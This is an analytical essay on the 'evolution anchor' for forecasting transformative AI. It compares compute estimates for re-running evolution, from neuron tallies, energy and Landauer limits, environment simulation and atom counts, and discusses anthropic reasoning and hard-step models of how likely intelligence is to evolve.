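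The disagreement about computation per neuron is deeper. Shulman and Bostrom use the same amount for every neuron, whereas Cotra's figures depend roughly on the number of synapses. A *C. elegans* neuron has about 25 synapses and a human neuron has thousands. If a whole human brain uses 10^15 FLOP/s, each neuron uses about 10,000 FLOP/s, or 300 times as much as a worm's. Small animals account for almost all of both totals, so counting by synapses lowers the estimate. It also seems the better method, because a neuron with more synapses has more inputs to combine.

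Cotra's total differs from the corrected low end of the 2012 range by only a factor of three, which is closer than the methods justify. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 1 FLOP/s per neuron for their low end, while Cotra assumed more computation per neuron but fewer neurons, and these differences partly offset each other. Both estimates also share their most important assumption, that a tally of all animal brains is the right thing to measure, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

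### Why the anchor gets only 10 percent

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor's weight of 10 percent by subtracting one probability from another. She thought there was a 90 percent chance that the evolution anchor or a smaller one would be enough computation with the algorithms of 2020, and an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon neural network anchor or a smaller one would be.

This makes the weight very sensitive to a judgment about neural networks. Cotra could see how someone might give the long-horizon anchor and everything below it a combined weight of one third instead of 80 percent. If that person kept the 90 percent, they would give the evolution anchor 57 percent, and it would dominate the forecast.

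The 90 percent is based partly on the progress AI had already made. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP would equal less than one second of evolutionary history, and the system should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. (Cotra's comparison has all animals together performing 3×10^24 FLOP/s, while her derivation uses 10^25, but the result is less than a second with either figure.) AI had also made substantial progress on recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation than evolution needed for the same abilities.

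This is good evidence that engineers can beat evolution on particular skills. It is weaker evidence about learning new skills quickly, the ability that concerned Cotra most. She acknowledged that the models of 2020 had not clearly shown this ability, though she thought they might just be too small.

Cotra also argued that nature's populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival in the wild is a noisy test of intelligence. She doubted that even experts could be confident that a training run of 10^41 FLOP would fail, because it would be so far beyond their experience. That is a fair reason not to be certain of failure, but it hardly justifies confidence that the run would succeed. Cotra thought a 25 percent chance of needing more computation than the evolution anchor might be defensible, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50 percent.

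Cotra said she had spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other hypothesis, and she expected that more research could easily improve its inputs. For the lifetime anchor, she had raised the biological figure by three orders of magnitude because engineers are less efficient than a child's brain. Her own arguments suggested that engineers could beat natural selection, which was a reason to lower the evolution figure, but she left its median at 10^41.

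One reason was that the tally might be too low. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Cotra called not lowering the median "an easy fudge" to make up for this.

Cotra also kept the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP so that it would stay above the long-horizon anchor, which is 10^38 FLOP and assumes a more efficient search method than evolution. Lowering the evolution anchor by more than three orders of magnitude would have implied that the less efficient method needs less computation. So 10^41 is partly a placeholder that relies on possible errors in opposite directions cancelling out. She used a wide probability distribution around it, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side.

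These features make the anchor more useful as a soft upper limit than as a best guess. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, treats it much this way in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calling the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can make much faster progress than natural selection's trial and error. The limit is soft because it assumes that re-running evolution would produce intelligence again. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that natural selection worked on whole organisms in their surroundings, so a count of neurons alone may be far too low.

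### From 10^41 to 10^36

The medians are estimates of how much computation training would have taken in 2020. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce them all, and that the evolution anchor could fall the most. Its requirement halves about every two years and can fall by five orders of magnitude, from 10^41 to about 10^36 FLOP by 2100.

The price of computation also falls, halving every 2.5 years until it reaches a millionth of its 2020 level. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a maximum of 1 percent of US GDP.

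These assumptions allow a rough check of whether the anchor becomes affordable. AlphaStar's price implies that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so it would eventually buy 10^23. One percent of American output was about $200 billion in the early 2020s and would be about $1.5 trillion in 2090 if the economy grew by 3 percent a year. The largest affordable run would then be about 1.5×10^35 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the lowered anchor.

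A factor of seven makes little difference when the uncertainty is several orders of magnitude. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound* reports that in Cotra's model, the chance that the evolution anchor is affordable reaches 50 percent around 2090 and then stays about level. Every other anchor passes 50 percent by 2060. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's best guess for all the anchors combined was an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Her conservative and aggressive settings gave 2 percent and 45 percent by 2036.

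The 2090 date depends on the five orders of magnitude from better algorithms. Without them, the largest affordable run would fall almost six orders of magnitude short of 10^41 FLOP, and the anchor would probably not be reached this century.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* argues against lowering the anchor to account for algorithmic progress. It bases the anchors on the claim that AI developers will not be much worse than nature at turning computation into intelligence, which is most plausible once they have the computation. The algorithms of 2020 were designed for runs many orders of magnitude smaller than 10^41 FLOP and might have been much worse than nature at using that much. If so, some of the later progress would only bring engineers level with evolution, and Cotra's model would be wrong to subtract all of it from the anchor.

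On the other hand, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, far faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra judged that better algorithms could reduce the computation needed by at most five orders of magnitude. At the reported rate, they would reach that limit in a little over ten years. From then on, the evolution anchor would depend on whether algorithms could save more than that.

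## Counts based on energy and on simulating the surroundings

Shulman and Bostrom, like Cotra, multiply a number of animals by an assumed amount of computation per neuron or per worm, and nobody knows either number well. Physicists know much more precisely how much energy Earth gets from the Sun. Since computation takes energy, that figure limits how much computation evolution can have done. Other critics accept the count of brains but object that it leaves out the world the animals lived in, which a re-run would have to simulate.

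### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. To erase a bit, a machine has to set it to the same value, say 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The memory then has one possible state where it used to have two, so it has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the machine has to give off some heat to make up for it. The least heat per bit is

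E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. *Bits per Joule* puts this at about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature, or 300 kelvin, so a joule is enough for at most 3.5×10^20 erasures. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is a hundred times smaller.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which never erases any, could in principle use less energy, but none of the computers in this comparison are reversible.

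### Erdil's estimate

The researcher Ege Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, used the limit to check Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list the steps. Earth absorbs about 4×10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates the same amount back into space. At 3 kelvin, that energy would be enough for about 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then makes four rough reductions.

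| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude | What is left, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 | 10^45 erasures |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP |
| Real physical systems don't work at the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Evolution used only a small part of the energy | 2 to 3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP |

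Erdil chooses 10^36 FLOP a year, towards the top of the final range, which is the cautious choice for an upper limit. Over a billion years, this comes to 10^45 FLOP.

The second reduction is easy to check against *AI timelines on the precipice*, which works out the circuit for adding two 32-bit whole numbers one bit at a time and counts 409 elementary logical operations. Multiplying two floating-point numbers takes several thousand operations, so Erdil's range is a little low for some kinds of arithmetic.

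We can check the second and third reductions together against the human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures a second. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP uses enough energy for seven million erasures. This is well within the range given by multiplying Erdil's two reductions, which is one million to a hundred million.

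### Ahuja and Schmidt's revision

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human to get a tighter limit. They reasoned that a joule of sunlight must on average have produced less computation than a joule of a person's food, because about half of all sunlight never reaches the ground and most of the rest does nothing that resembles information processing. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy available by the energy a person uses per FLOP. One version counts only the energy the brain uses, and the other counts everything the person eats.

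They report upper limits of 6×10^40 FLOP for the brain version and 2×10^40 for the body version. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt suggest 2×10^40 as a better upper limit.

These figures don't follow from the method. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of absorbed sunlight is 4×10^33 joules, so the brain version should give 2×10^47 FLOP. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, so the body version should give 4×10^46 FLOP. Both results are more than a million times the reported limits.

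The likely cause is that their calculation covers a single year of sunlight, probably just the part that reaches the ground, and leaves out the factor of a billion years. Their best guesses are 8.67×10^37 FLOP for the brain and 1.79×10^37 for the body. Dividing each by the corresponding efficiency gives the same energy, 1.73×10^24 joules, which is less than half of what Earth absorbs in one year. Their highest figure for the Landauer method, 6.19×10^46, also matches this energy at 3 kelvin.

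With that factor restored, the best guesses become 2×10^46 and 9×10^46 FLOP, and the upper limits become 2×10^49 and 6×10^49. The revision then sets a looser limit than Erdil's 10^45 and gives no reason to lower Cotra's anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt warned that their post was a draft that might not be fully fact-checked.

Following the energy through the food chain makes the corrected method more informative. Plants and algae store roughly a thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Suppose animals get a tenth of that, and nervous systems use 2 percent of what animals eat. Nervous systems then receive two millionths of the sunlight, which reduces the estimate from 2×10^47 FLOP to 4×10^41. This is within a factor of four of Cotra's figure and doesn't require counting worms or insects. It assumes that small brains do as much computation per joule as human brains.

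That assumption is hard to test, since even Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records a discussion with Carlsmith about whether Landauer's principle can set an upper limit on the computation required. Wolpert thinks the brain's large energy use suggests that evolution has made it very efficient, but that researchers are still "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works".

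### The electricity for 10^41 FLOP

Engineers would have to do this computation on chips instead of brains. The H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, which at its speed of about 2×10^15 FLOP/s gives 2.8×10^12 FLOP per joule. Its 2020 predecessor, the A100, is nearly as efficient. A comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* cites 624 teraFLOP/s and 250 watts from the data sheet, which gives 2.5×10^12 FLOP per joule. On these figures, a brain does almost twenty times as much computation per joule as an H100.

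At the H100's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take about 3.5×10^28 joules. The world uses roughly 6×10^20 joules a year for all purposes, so this is about 60 million years of world energy use, or about 9,000 years of all the sunlight Earth absorbs. A chip ten times as efficient would reduce these figures to about six million and 900 years, respectively.

The Landauer limit restricts how much energy better chips can save. At room temperature, with 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the minimum for 10^41 FLOP is 3×10^23 joules, which is a month of sunlight or around 500 years of world energy use. Real chips probably can't get very close to the limit. A commenter on Erdil's post argues that reliable switching takes about one electronvolt, more than fifty times the Landauer minimum, and that most of a chip's energy may go into sending signals along its wires.

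Energy also constrains Cotra's forecast. Even the lowered anchor of 10^36 FLOP would take about 600 years of world energy use on H100s. In the forecast, a dollar eventually buys about 10^23 FLOP. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 7.2×10^7 joules of electricity, so the chips would need to be about 500 times as energy-efficient as an H100 even if the hardware were free. The Landauer limit allows this, since it permits efficiency another 250 times higher, but such chips would be nearly thirty times as efficient as a brain.

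### What an energy limit can bound

Erdil's figure is an upper limit on past computation. A re-run could need more, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. Ahuja and Schmidt make this point about simulating the whole Earth, but it also applies to much smaller systems.

Proteins fold all the time in every cell, and a small one can fold into its working shape in a thousandth of a second. A computer simulating this atom by atom typically advances in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), so it needs 10^12 steps. With 100,000 atoms, most of them in the surrounding water, and 1,000 FLOP per atom per step, the total is 10^20 FLOP. An H100 would use about 36 megajoules to do this, roughly the energy in a litre of petrol.

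Simulating a process can also take less energy than the process itself, when the details don't matter. A pocket calculator adds numbers with far less energy than a person does. The energy limit therefore applies to a re-run only if the simulation computes what brains compute and leaves out the chemistry, and if simulating everything around the brains takes little computation by comparison.

### Neurons need a world

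Many critics doubt that simulating the surroundings would take little computation. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, says he finds the anchor unusually persuasive, because he accepts that literally re-running evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people. But he objects that Cotra counts only the neurons. What a neuron does depends on the signals that reach it, and those depend on the world outside. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo needed a simulated Go board as well as a neural network. Simulating the board takes a trivial amount of computation, but simulating the environment for evolution might take much more.

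The mathematician Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. Lin thought a re-run would need a complex environment and a set of possible brain designs as broad as the one evolution searched. It would also need bodies, or at least the senses and limbs that connect a brain to its environment. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doubted that building such an environment would delay engineers, but thought that running it could take a significant share of the computation.

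Sempere offers a low and a high reference point. The recommended hardware for Minecraft, a computer game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks, can do about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion weather-forecasting supercomputer can do 6×10^16 FLOP/s.

The Minecraft hardware would do 5×10^27 FLOP over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, and the weather computer would do 6×10^32. Adding either to 10^41 FLOP would make no visible difference. Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated 4×10^29 FLOP for an older atmospheric model by assuming that the whole computer it ran on, Japan's Earth Simulator, would run for 10^16 seconds. This is an overestimate, as they acknowledge, because the machine simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes. At 4×10^16 FLOP per simulated day, simulating 10^16 seconds would take only about 5×10^27 FLOP.

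But neither program simulates anything like the surroundings of an evolving animal. A computer running Minecraft draws the small part of a world that one player can see. A weather model divides the air into cells that are kilometres across, and leaves out the food and shelter that a worm would need. The computation needed for a suitable world depends on whether the detail scales with the area of the planet, the number of animals or the number of atoms.

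### A graphics card for every worm

One reader who replied to Sempere worked through the first two cases. By Cotra's figures, all the brains alive at one time perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so another 4×10^24 for the world would add only 40%. Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A square 10 metres on a side would get about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the computing power of a high-end graphics card. The reader thought this would probably be enough for a very detailed simulation, and noted that simulating a smaller planet, or using the computing power only where there are animals, would take less.

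Sempere wasn't sure that the world could be divided so cleanly into squares. Animals and objects cross from one square to the next, so neighbouring computers have to exchange information constantly to keep the border consistent. Waiting for that information can make a run too slow to be practical, even if the total FLOP is feasible.

The number of worms is a bigger problem for the calculation. With 10^21 nematodes alive, an average square would contain about 200 million of them, leaving around 5,000 FLOP/s per worm to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats. The reader also noticed this and calculated that giving every worm the 10^11 FLOP/s of a modest graphics card would add seven orders of magnitude, bringing the total to about 10^48 FLOP. Learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict what a player will see next, don't avoid this problem if each creature needs its own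 view.

The reader preferred to give cards only to creatures about the size of a person. Within the original allowance, ten billion of them could each have about 4×10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photographic surroundings. This is reasonable if worms contribute little to the evolution of intelligence. But worms account for most of the computation in Cotra's total, so anyone who assumes this should probably leave out worm brains too, and 10^41 would no longer be the right starting point.

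Cotra thought the model would probably take more computation than its surroundings. Her evidence was that AI systems playing video games used about as much computation as the games did, and that larger models could still improve at the same games. This is reasonable evidence about training on games, but weaker evidence about a re-run in which the environment includes plants, weather, disease and 10^21 other animals.

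The importance of simulating the surroundings depends on how much computation it takes relative to simulating the neurons. Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere quotes, suggested that an extra 10 percent would be lost in the uncertainty, while leaving out a factor of ten would be a mistake and leaving out a factor of 10^10 "a disaster". Simulating the world per unit of area adds about 50 percent, and simulating it per worm multiplies the total by ten million.

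### Counting cells and atoms

The most demanding estimates don't separate the brain from its surroundings, an approach that *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* defends. Counting the brain's activity makes sense for a child's learning, which improves the brain, but evolution improves DNA, and only through the survival of whole organisms. The essay concludes that activity in neurons deserves no special status over activity in the heart, the gut or the outside world, and that a true upper limit should cover molecules.

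The essay allows 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people and multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second, for 10^16 seconds, this comes to

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

(The essay gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider a typo.) The essay doesn't explain the factor of a million. That factor gives 10^44 atoms, which would weigh about a seventh as much as the atmosphere. This is more than enough for living things but too few for the oceans. One FLOP per atom per second is also far too little, as the essay states. With femtosecond steps, even one FLOP per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP.

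The DNA-based counts that Yampolskiy collects range from 10^48 to 10^56 operations, between Cotra's total and the atom-level one. Storing the biosphere's roughly 5×10^37 letters of DNA would also take around 10^21 computers with the storage of the leading machines of the time.

*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) counts operations at a smaller scale, in protein fibres inside cells. Kurian's group found in experiments that many molecules in these fibres can share the energy of a single particle of light, a quantum effect called superradiance. Kurian proposes that each fibre could perform up to 10^13 logical operations a second. With 100 fibres in every complex cell on Earth, this gives more than 10^41 operations a second. The total over the age of the Earth is about 7×10^58 operations, and Kurian sets the upper limit at 10^60.

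The experiments support the quantum effect, which Kurian's group detected in the light the fibres give off. They don't show that a cell uses it to compute, and Kurian presents the total as a conjecture about what life could have done. The paper's more conventional estimate is more useful here. Kurian divides the carbon in animal brains by the carbon in a typical neuron to get about 2×10^22 neurons, and assumes each performs 1,000 operations a second. This gives roughly 10^25 operations a second, the same as Cotra's figure. The match is partly luck, since Kurian counts about fifteen times fewer neurons than Cotra and assumes thirty times as many operations for each.

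### An abstract environment instead

Shulman and Bostrom anticipated the demand for realism. They accept that a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would be utterly infeasible, but think such accuracy is almost certainly unnecessary. The best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the closest copy of nature, and engineers could build one that rewards abstract reasoning directly, with no need for fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. (Egan's billionaire also uses a world with simplified physics.)

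The Avida experiment gives this some support. Its environment was little more than a list of rewards and took almost no computation to run, yet EQU often evolved as long as simpler functions were also rewarded. So a sequence of tasks that build on one another mattered much more than realism, at least for logic functions. Yampolskiy also doubts that a shortage of complex environments limits evolutionary algorithms. He points to the internet, where self-modifying viruses already exist, and to virtual worlds such as Second Life. These environments are complex, but they were built for people, and nobody has shown that they offer small enough steps for something that starts with a few hundred neurons.

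The reply makes the estimate less reliable as an upper limit. The evolution anchor is appealing because evolution is known to have worked at least once, in the world as it was. An abstract environment takes less computation but loses that guarantee, so the argument depends on engineers knowing which features of nature were needed. One reader made this objection to Sempere's critics, arguing that an estimate meant as a generous upper limit should include nature's complications, even if they are probably irrelevant.

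Ahuja and Schmidt met the same difficulty when they spent about 15 hours trying to find the simplest simulated world that would be enough. Simulating only what human senses can perceive would leave out microbes, which people can't see but which shaped human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and fewer mutations, and skipping the uneventful periods would require knowing in advance when they occurred. They gave up because any answer would have been a guess about what might be enough, no longer based on what evolution actually took.

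### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates in order of size, using the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range to place it. The rows for DNA and protein fibres count other kinds of operation, which cannot be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate. None of the totals allows for failed runs.

| Estimate | Total (FLOP unless stated) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, as reported | 2×10^40 to 6×10^40 | Sunlight at the efficiency of a human body or brain, apparently for one year |
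| Cotra | 10^41 | All animal brains, mostly nematodes; no bodies or surroundings |
| Cotra's brains plus a weather model | 10^41 | The same, with 6×10^32 for the atmosphere |
| Cotra's brains plus a graphics card per 100 square metres | 1.5×10^41 | The same, with a detailed world that all the animals share |
| Shulman and Bostrom, with the low end corrected | 3×10^41 to 4×10^51 | 10^25 neurons for a billion years, from abstract to very detailed models; no surroundings |
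| Sunlight that reaches brains through the food chain | 4×10^41 | Two millionths of absorbed sunlight, at a human brain's efficiency |
| Erdil | 10^45 | A ceiling on computation by living things, from Earth's energy; not the cost of simulating them |
| Cotra's brains plus a graphics card per worm | 10^48 | All animal brains, with separate surroundings for each animal |
| DNA counts in Yampolskiy | 10^48 to 10^56 operations | Copying or reading DNA in all cells, mostly microbes |
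| Ahuja and Schmidt, with a billion years restored | 2×10^49 to 6×10^49 | Upper limits from sunlight at a human's efficiency |
| Kurian | 10^60 operations | A conjectured ceiling for protein fibres in all complex cells |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound*, corrected | 10^60 | 10^44 atoms at one FLOP per second each; brains, bodies and some surroundings |

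## Whether the evolution of intelligence depended on luck

The number of runs needed depends on how often evolution produces human-level intelligence. If it does so on only one in N planets like Earth, a faithful re-run has a 1 in N chance of success. Success would then take about N runs on average, and about 3N runs would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If N is 1,000, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP rises to an average of 10^44.

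Evolution's success on Earth is poor evidence about N, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it succeeded. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Lenski and colleagues knew that 27 of their 50 Avida populations had failed to evolve EQU, but nobody has counted the planets where life never got beyond microbes.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme scenarios. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, which both evolutionary arguments require, most planets with life produce human-level minds. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces such minds. Using Cotra's figure, reliably re-running evolution would then take about 10^1041 FLOP. In both scenarios, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it.

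Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence here suggests that sonar is not that hard to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because anyone who considers the question lives on a planet with intelligent life, however hard it was to evolve.

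### God's Coin Toss

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main answers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

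Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since everyone wakes up in a room either way. Seeing a number from 1 to 10 makes heads more likely, because everyone has such a number after heads but only 1 percent of people do after tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

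Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails produces 100 times as many people as heads, so you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely. Seeing a low room number favours heads by the same factor, which brings you back to even odds.

| Rule | Chance of heads before seeing the number | Chance of heads after seeing it |
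|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

For the evolution of intelligence, the two rules give very different results. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the bare fact that we evolved favours neither scenario, because all such beings live on planets where evolution produced intelligence, whichever scenario is true. SSA still allows conclusions about traits that observers don't need. For example, if you thought it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

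Under SIA, our existence alone almost settles the matter. Non-hard Intelligence implies 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so its odds go up by a factor of 10^1000. Even if all the fossil and genetic evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by 10^24 to one, someone who accepts SIA would still think Non-hard Intelligence 10^976 times as likely.

Two other considerations weaken this slightly. People evolved late in Earth's history and see no aliens, and few civilisations would observe this if intelligence arose quickly everywhere. Advanced civilisations might also run simulations of people like us, in which case a few civilisations could account for as many observers as millions would. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. That is a tiny factor compared with 10^1000, but it could still greatly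 increase the computation required. A success rate of one planet in a million would raise 10^41 FLOP to 10^47.

Shulman gives an example in which reasoning like this seems obviously right. A radio show flips a coin and calls one number from the telephone directory if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. But listeners who don't get a call still exist and can notice that their phones didn't ring, whereas people who never existed can't notice anything. It's unclear whether the analogy holds despite this difference.

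Many people also distrust SIA because it draws such strong conclusions from so little evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one, without any astronomical evidence. Shulman calls the case for easy intelligence "almost an a priori argument". Some philosophers accept these consequences, but those who don't need biological evidence to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

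### Crows, elephants and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every necessary precursor of their intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that they will find the same abilities in animals that aren't their ancestors. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently, is therefore evidence that the trait is not extremely hard to evolve.

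The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and nematodes and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses nonetheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and the use of tools. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

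On this evidence, the steps from a worm's nervous system to fairly sophisticated learning probably didn't require rare luck. But Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus or a crow may think in a way that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program can play brilliantly but can't be adapted to do much else. They add that all these animals share the results of any lucky events that happened before their lineages diverged. By their account, nervous systems evolved only once. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had, and something equally obscure in that ancestor might have made large brains possible.

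There is also no second example of human-level intelligence. This may be only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level tends to take over. Humans are already the dominant tool-users, and all other hominids of comparable ability are extinct. A civilisation would usually find itself alone on its planet even if its kind of intelligence were easy to evolve.

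Whether birds are a separate case of intelligence evolving depends on what their common ancestor with mammals could already do. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a review, describes the abilities of crows and parrots as comparable to those of chimpanzees, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Birds and mammals either inherited the circuits for complex thought from a lizardlike animal that lived 320 million years ago or evolved them separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a set of studies published in *Science* in February 2025 as the best evidence yet on this question.

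Two of these studies, from a team led by the neuroscientist Fernando García-Moreno, concern the pallium, the part of the brain that forms the neocortex in mammals. The team compared developing brains in birds, reptiles and mammals, examining which genes individual cells use and where those cells lie in the tissue. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) reports the main conclusion that the brains perform comparable functions but develop by different means and from different types of cell. *Rethinking brain evolution* reports that the neurons responsible for cognition in birds and mammals originate at different places and times in the embryo.

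Birds and mammals share inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity and have stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years. Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* reports that most of the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, evolved separately, although a few types in birds resemble ones in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The sensory areas of a bird's pallium also have layers and columns like those of a cortex, according to *Conscious birds*.

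The common ancestor of birds and mammals supplied some of the parts, and capable brains evolved from them at least twice. This makes it hard to believe that evolving a crow's or a chimpanzee's brain from a lizardlike one took a one-in-a-trillion accident. Octopuses extend the argument to a much simpler common ancestor. Neither case shows whether the origin of neurons or the change from apes to people depended on luck.

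### Hard steps and Earth's deadline

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion years. Intelligence took roughly four-fifths of the time available. Evolution and the life of a star depend on unrelated processes, so Carter saw no reason why they should take similar amounts of time.

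If intelligence typically evolved much faster than it did on Earth, we should have appeared when Earth was young. If the typical time were about the same as the Sun's lifetime, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining option, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet has. On most planets it would then never evolve, and on the few where it did, it would usually appear late in the time available.

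In this model, a hard step is a transition expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated such steps with an example about picking locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Five locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick by trial and error. Somebody has one hour to open all five in order, and you hear only about the attempts that succeed. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened fastest, but the other three took similar times, although the fifth is a hundred times as hard as the third. A lock that normally took a million years would also take a similar time, because in a successful attempt it must have opened within the hour.

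The mathematics is short. Let T be the time available and τ1, τ2 and so on the average times for n hard steps. If each τ is much longer than T, the chance of finishing in time is roughly

(T/τ1) × (T/τ2) × … × (T/τn) / n!

where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The difficulties of the steps determine how many planets succeed, but they have almost no effect on the dates at which the steps occur on those planets. The dates are like n points scattered at random over the available time. The gaps between them are about equal on average, and so is the gap between the last step and the deadline.

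This limits the number of hard steps, because a planet that had to complete many of them would usually finish just before the end of its habitable period. Among planets that complete n hard steps within a habitable period of length T, the fraction that finish by time t is (t/T)^n. For Earth, with 4.5 billion of 5.6 billion years gone, that fraction is 80 percent for one step, about 21 percent for seven, 1 percent for twenty and three in ten billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence for fewer than eight, though 21 percent is too high to rule out seven. They also infer with high confidence that there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

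The limit applies to the number of steps, not their difficulty. If there were five steps, each expected to take a hundred times as long as Earth stays habitable, about one planet in a trillion would succeed. If each were expected to take a million times Earth's habitable period, one in 10^32 would succeed. The fossils on the successful planets would look the same in both cases.

The computation needed for a re-run depends more on when the lucky steps happened than on how many there were. A re-run that starts with simple nervous systems doesn't need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, however lucky those were, so only later lucky steps add to the computation required.

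### Slow steps or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). Earlier authors had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the steps in advance and estimated the expected time for each. Their fullest version uses four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and language and intelligence.

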